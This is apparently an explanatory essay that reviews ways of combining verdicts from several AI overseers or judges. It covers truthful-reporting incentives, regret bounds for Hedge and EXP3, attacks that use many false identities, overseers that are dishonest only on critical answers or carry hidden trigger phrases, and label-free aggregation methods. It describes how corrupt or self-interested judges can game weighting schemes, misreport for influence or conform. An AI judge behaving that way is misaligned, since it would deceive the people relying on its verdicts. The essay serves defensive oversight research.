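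*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) claims a method that gets truthful reports and has regret of order √T with both kinds of feedback. In its setting, workers report how likely it is that one of two answers is right, and the platform checks the truth at the end of every round. The regret bound for full information is 3√(T ln K / 2), or 306 in the running example. If the check is wrong with probability ε, the average regret per round rises by at most 2ε.

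These results don't improve on those of Freeman and colleagues, because the two works define influence differently. Hao and Duan assume that a worker wants the highest expected sum of its weights over the whole run, before the platform divides each weight by the total. In the full-information setting, they multiply the weight by 1 − α × loss, where α is the learning rate. Roughgarden and Schrijvers had already shown that this update is truthful for such weights one round ahead. A worker that cares about its share of the total weight can still gain by reporting 0.61 instead of 0.50.

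Expected weight is also an odd thing to maximize over a long run. If the overseer that believes 0.7 reports 0.75 for 10,000 rounds under Hedge with η = 0.5, its expected weight is about 22,000 times what honest reports would give it. But that average is high because of a few extremely lucky runs, and in a typical run its weight ends up at about 1/270,000 of the honest level. An overseer that wants to be influential in most runs should report honestly even under Hedge, at least if the other overseers' reports don't give it a reason to deviate.

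In Hao and Duan's simulations with 50 workers, the average regret of their own method fell as the runs got longer, but Hedge's did not. Self-interested misreporting alone is hard to square with Hedge's result, because it would be slight. At the learning rate they used for 500 rounds, 0.083, a worker whose true belief is 0.7 would maximize its expected weight by reporting about 0.707. The simulated workers presumably misreported by much more than was in their interest.

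### Many false identities

An attacker may enter the same corrupt overseer under many names. Nine copies can outvote eight honest overseers in a simple vote, but copies do little harm to a learner that scores every overseer against the same label. Adding 1,000 corrupt identities to the panel of eight raises Hedge's bound from 102 to 186. Under bandit feedback, the learner must test the identities one at a time, and EXP3's bound exceeds 10,000 once the panel has about 750 members.

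If the company knows which organisation is behind each overseer, it can give each organisation a fixed share of the starting weight, so that registering extra names adds no weight. The bound of 102 then still holds for an honest overseer that starts with one eighth of the weight, however many names the other organisations register. The company still pays for the extra calls unless it also limits how many overseers each organisation may enter.

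False identities are harder to resist when no common label exists. Suppose many companies share their experience with AI judges, and each company can tell only whether a judge served its own purposes. False companies can then praise bad judges. Christiano (2014) studies a general version of this problem in *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*. In each round, two of N users may interact if both agree. Each then receives a payoff between −ρ and ρ and sees only its own. AI judges, like merchants or films, can be modeled as users that always agree to interact and always receive a payoff of zero.

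The protocol keeps a table with the probability that each pair of users should interact, and every entry starts at 1. After each round, an online learning method proposes to join some pairs and cut others, and the protocol moves the table a small step in that direction. If a group of honest users were doing badly, a fixed rule that repeatedly joined its members with each other and cut them off from outsiders would have produced better results. But the online learning method does nearly as well as any such rule, so no group of honest users can be doing very badly.

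Christiano proves that every group of users that follows the protocol does nearly as well as if its members had dealt only with each other from the start. The group's total shortfall is of order ρN^(1/3)T^(2/3). The guarantee holds for all such groups at once, so companies with different standards don't need to agree on what makes a good judge.

Each false identity adds to the shortfall, whereas under Hedge the shortfall grows only with ln K. If users have k interactions each on average, one more identity adds an amount of order ρk^(2/3), and no protocol can reduce this below order ρ√k. Ignoring constants, with ρ = 1 and k = 1,000, an honest user loses about 200 points if half of the identities are honest. If only a tenth are honest, the user loses 1,000, and the guarantee is meaningless until the users have interacted far more often.

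Christiano notes that earlier systems limited the damage per false identity more tightly, but only where a decision-maker could get useful advice from the same source many times. A company with a fixed panel and its own audits is in that easier position. The protocol also assumes that identities are verifiable, so an attacker can create new ones but can't impersonate an honest user. And it doesn't give honest users a reason to report truthfully.

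### Overseers that are honest except where it matters

Giving each overseer a single weight can hide a failure on rare but critical answers. Suppose 10% of answers are critical. One overseer is right on all the ordinary answers and wrong on all the critical ones, so its overall error rate is 10%. Another errs on 12% of both kinds. With enough labels, Hedge gives nearly all the weight to the first, although the second is right on 88% of critical answers and the first on none. The company can correct this by counting errors on critical answers more heavily or by keeping separate weights for them, but both methods need labels on those answers.

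Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) argue in *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits* that every method needs such labels. Comparing two possible worlds shows why. In both, all overseers are right on the ordinary answers, and groups A and B always give opposite verdicts on the critical ones.

- In one world, A is honest and right about every critical answer.
- In the other, B is honest and right about every critical answer.

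The overseers give the same verdicts in both worlds, so a learner without audits behaves the same way in both. If it follows A on a fraction q of the critical answers, it is wrong on a fraction 1 − q of them in the world where A is right and on a fraction q in the world where B is right. At least one of these fractions is one half or more, so with 1,000 critical answers out of 10,000, the learner makes at least 500 errors in one of the worlds, while an overseer from the honest group would have made none. Regret grows in proportion to T however the learner combines the verdicts.

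The sizes of the groups make no difference to the argument. If A has six members and B has two, siding with the majority is right in one world and wrong every time in the other. (The pair of worlds that Ghasemi and Crowley print doesn't quite work, because all the evaluators agree on the critical items in one of them and not in the other, but their conclusion holds.)

One correct audit of a critical answer is enough to tell these two worlds apart. With random audits of 5% of answers, the first such audit comes after 200 rounds on average. If only one answer in 1,000 is critical, it comes after 20,000 rounds on average, twice the length of the run. Audits of ordinary answers don't help, because both groups are right about them.

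If the company can recognize the critical answers, it can run Hedge on them separately and audit them more often. If 500 audits are spread at random over all 10,000 answers, about 50 will be of critical ones, and the regret bound is 144 for the 1,000 critical answers and 433 for the rest. If half of the audits go to critical answers, the bounds are 64 and 580. The total is higher, but this is probably better if errors on critical answers do much more harm.

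### Learning where to trust each overseer

Often nobody knows in advance which answers an overseer will get wrong. Ghasemi and Crowley propose a method, CESA-LinUCB, that learns this from audits. It describes each situation with d numbers and works as follows.

1. For each evaluator, predict from the d numbers how likely it is to be reliable in this situation.
2. Choose an action with LinUCB, using estimates that give more influence to feedback from evaluators with a high predicted reliability at the time.
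3. Receive scores for that action from all the evaluators.
4. With probability p, audit the action, and adjust each evaluator's trust model according to whether its score matched the result.

Ignoring logarithmic factors, the regret is at most of order

√(T D / p) + d√T + εT

where D measures how complicated the boundary is between the situations in which an evaluator is reliable and those in which it isn't. For a linear boundary, D = d + 1. The last term allows for a bias of up to ε in evaluators that count as reliable. With d = 20, T = 10,000 and p = 0.05, the first two terms are about 2,050 and 2,000 even before constants and logarithms, so the bound is useful mainly for showing how regret depends on audits.

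In the main test, only two of the ten evaluators were honest. Three were truthful in half the situations and reversed their scores in the other half, and five gave every action a score of about 1. CESA-LinUCB learned to rely on the honest two, and its total regret levelled off near 100. Ordinary LinUCB's regret kept growing in proportion to time, and a version that used the median score had even higher regret. Neither baseline uses the audits, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the trust models and how much from having correct labels.

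Ghasemi and Crowley found that the trust models failed to converge at audit rates below about 1%. Performance improved steeply as the rate rose to about 5%, and changed little above that. In a run of 5,000 rounds, those rates amount to about 50 and 250 audits. As with Hedge, the number of audits matters more than the rate, so 5% isn't a general rule.

The test also favoured the method because the data were synthetic, the evaluators' behaviour didn't change, and a linear boundary separated the situations in which the partly dishonest evaluators lied from those in which they didn't. An overseer with a hidden trigger, such as approving anything that contains a particular rare phrase, would be much harder to catch, because the d numbers might not record the phrase and random audits might never include it. The method also depends on informative audits, so it offers no protection against an attacker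 who can corrupt them.

### Combining verdicts without labels

Some methods resist corrupt judges without any labels. RoPoLL, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tolerates corruption of up to half of a jury of AI judges. The median shows how this is possible. If three of seven judges are corrupt, the median score always lies between the lowest and highest honest scores, whatever those three report, but four corrupt judges can move it anywhere.

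This doesn't contradict the two-worlds argument. If the company knows that most of its judges are honest on every kind of answer, it can rule out the world in which the smaller group is right and trust the majority without audits. But the assumption has to hold on the critical answers in particular, and the company can't confirm that from the verdicts. In the test with ten evaluators, eight were corrupt in half of the situations and five in the other half, so no robust average could be relied on.

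Dawid and Skene's 1979 method also starts from agreement between judges. It first guesses the correct labels, usually by majority vote. Then, much like AGORA, it alternates between estimating each judge's error rates and revising the guesses. This works well if the judges err independently and most are better than chance. But the model fits the verdicts equally well with all the labels and every judge's error rates reversed. Starting from the majority vote normally selects the version in which the majority is mostly right.

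In an extreme example from Hao and Duan, one worker is always right and all the others are always wrong, so the method can settle on the majority's answers and be wrong in every round. They also show that the method rewards conformity. Suppose it currently assumes that each of eight judges is right 70% of the time, and seven approve an answer. If the eighth rejects it, the method calculates a 0.6% chance that the rejection is correct. If the eighth approves, the chance that the approval is correct is 99.9%. The eighth judge would therefore get a better record by approving, even if it is fairly sure that the answer is harmful. The method also gives each judge the same error rates on all items, so it can't represent a judge that is dishonest only on critical answers.

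Honest judges can also be wrong together, for instance because they all prefer longer answers. *VoirDire* (Shin and Sala, 2026) proves a result much like the two-worlds argument for this case. Suppose every judge's score is a mixture of two independent influences, quality and length. Without further assumptions, we can't tell which of the two is quality, even with unlimited scores, because swapping them leaves the pattern of scores unchanged.

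Their method, VoirDire, gets the missing information from rewritten answers. A program or a language model changes something that shouldn't matter, such as formatting, length or the order of two answers, in a way meant to preserve the content. The same judges score both versions. If their scores change together, they share a sensitivity to that feature. VoirDire reduces the part of the scores that varies with such changes. It then weights the judges so that the combined score varies a lot between different answers but little between an answer and its rewrite.

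Shin and Sala tested it on 12 datasets with panels of 11 or 20 small open-weight judges. Here are four of the results, with the best of the other methods for combining judges in each case:

| Dataset | Measure | Plain average | Best other method | VoirDire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | Mean error (lower is better) | 1.089 | 0.694 | 0.508 |
| HelpSteer2 | Mean error (lower is better) | 0.981 | 0.981 | 0.951 |
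| RewardBench 2 | Accuracy | 59.6% | 60.5% | 65.8% |
| CivilComments | Accuracy | 71.5% | 74.7% | 73.9% |

VoirDire did best on every dataset except CivilComments, though several of the gains were as small as the one on HelpSteer2. Making the rewrites requires no labels, but Shin and Sala used labelled validation data to select the types of rewrite and to set how strongly the method corrects the scores.

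Rewrites can expose a bias only if somebody thinks to test for it and can change the relevant feature without changing the quality of the answer. They would catch judges that all reward padding, and they might catch a trigger phrase if a rewrite happened to remove it. When two groups of judges disagree about whether the content is harmful, rewrites can't show which group is right, so the company needs to audit some of the disputed answers.
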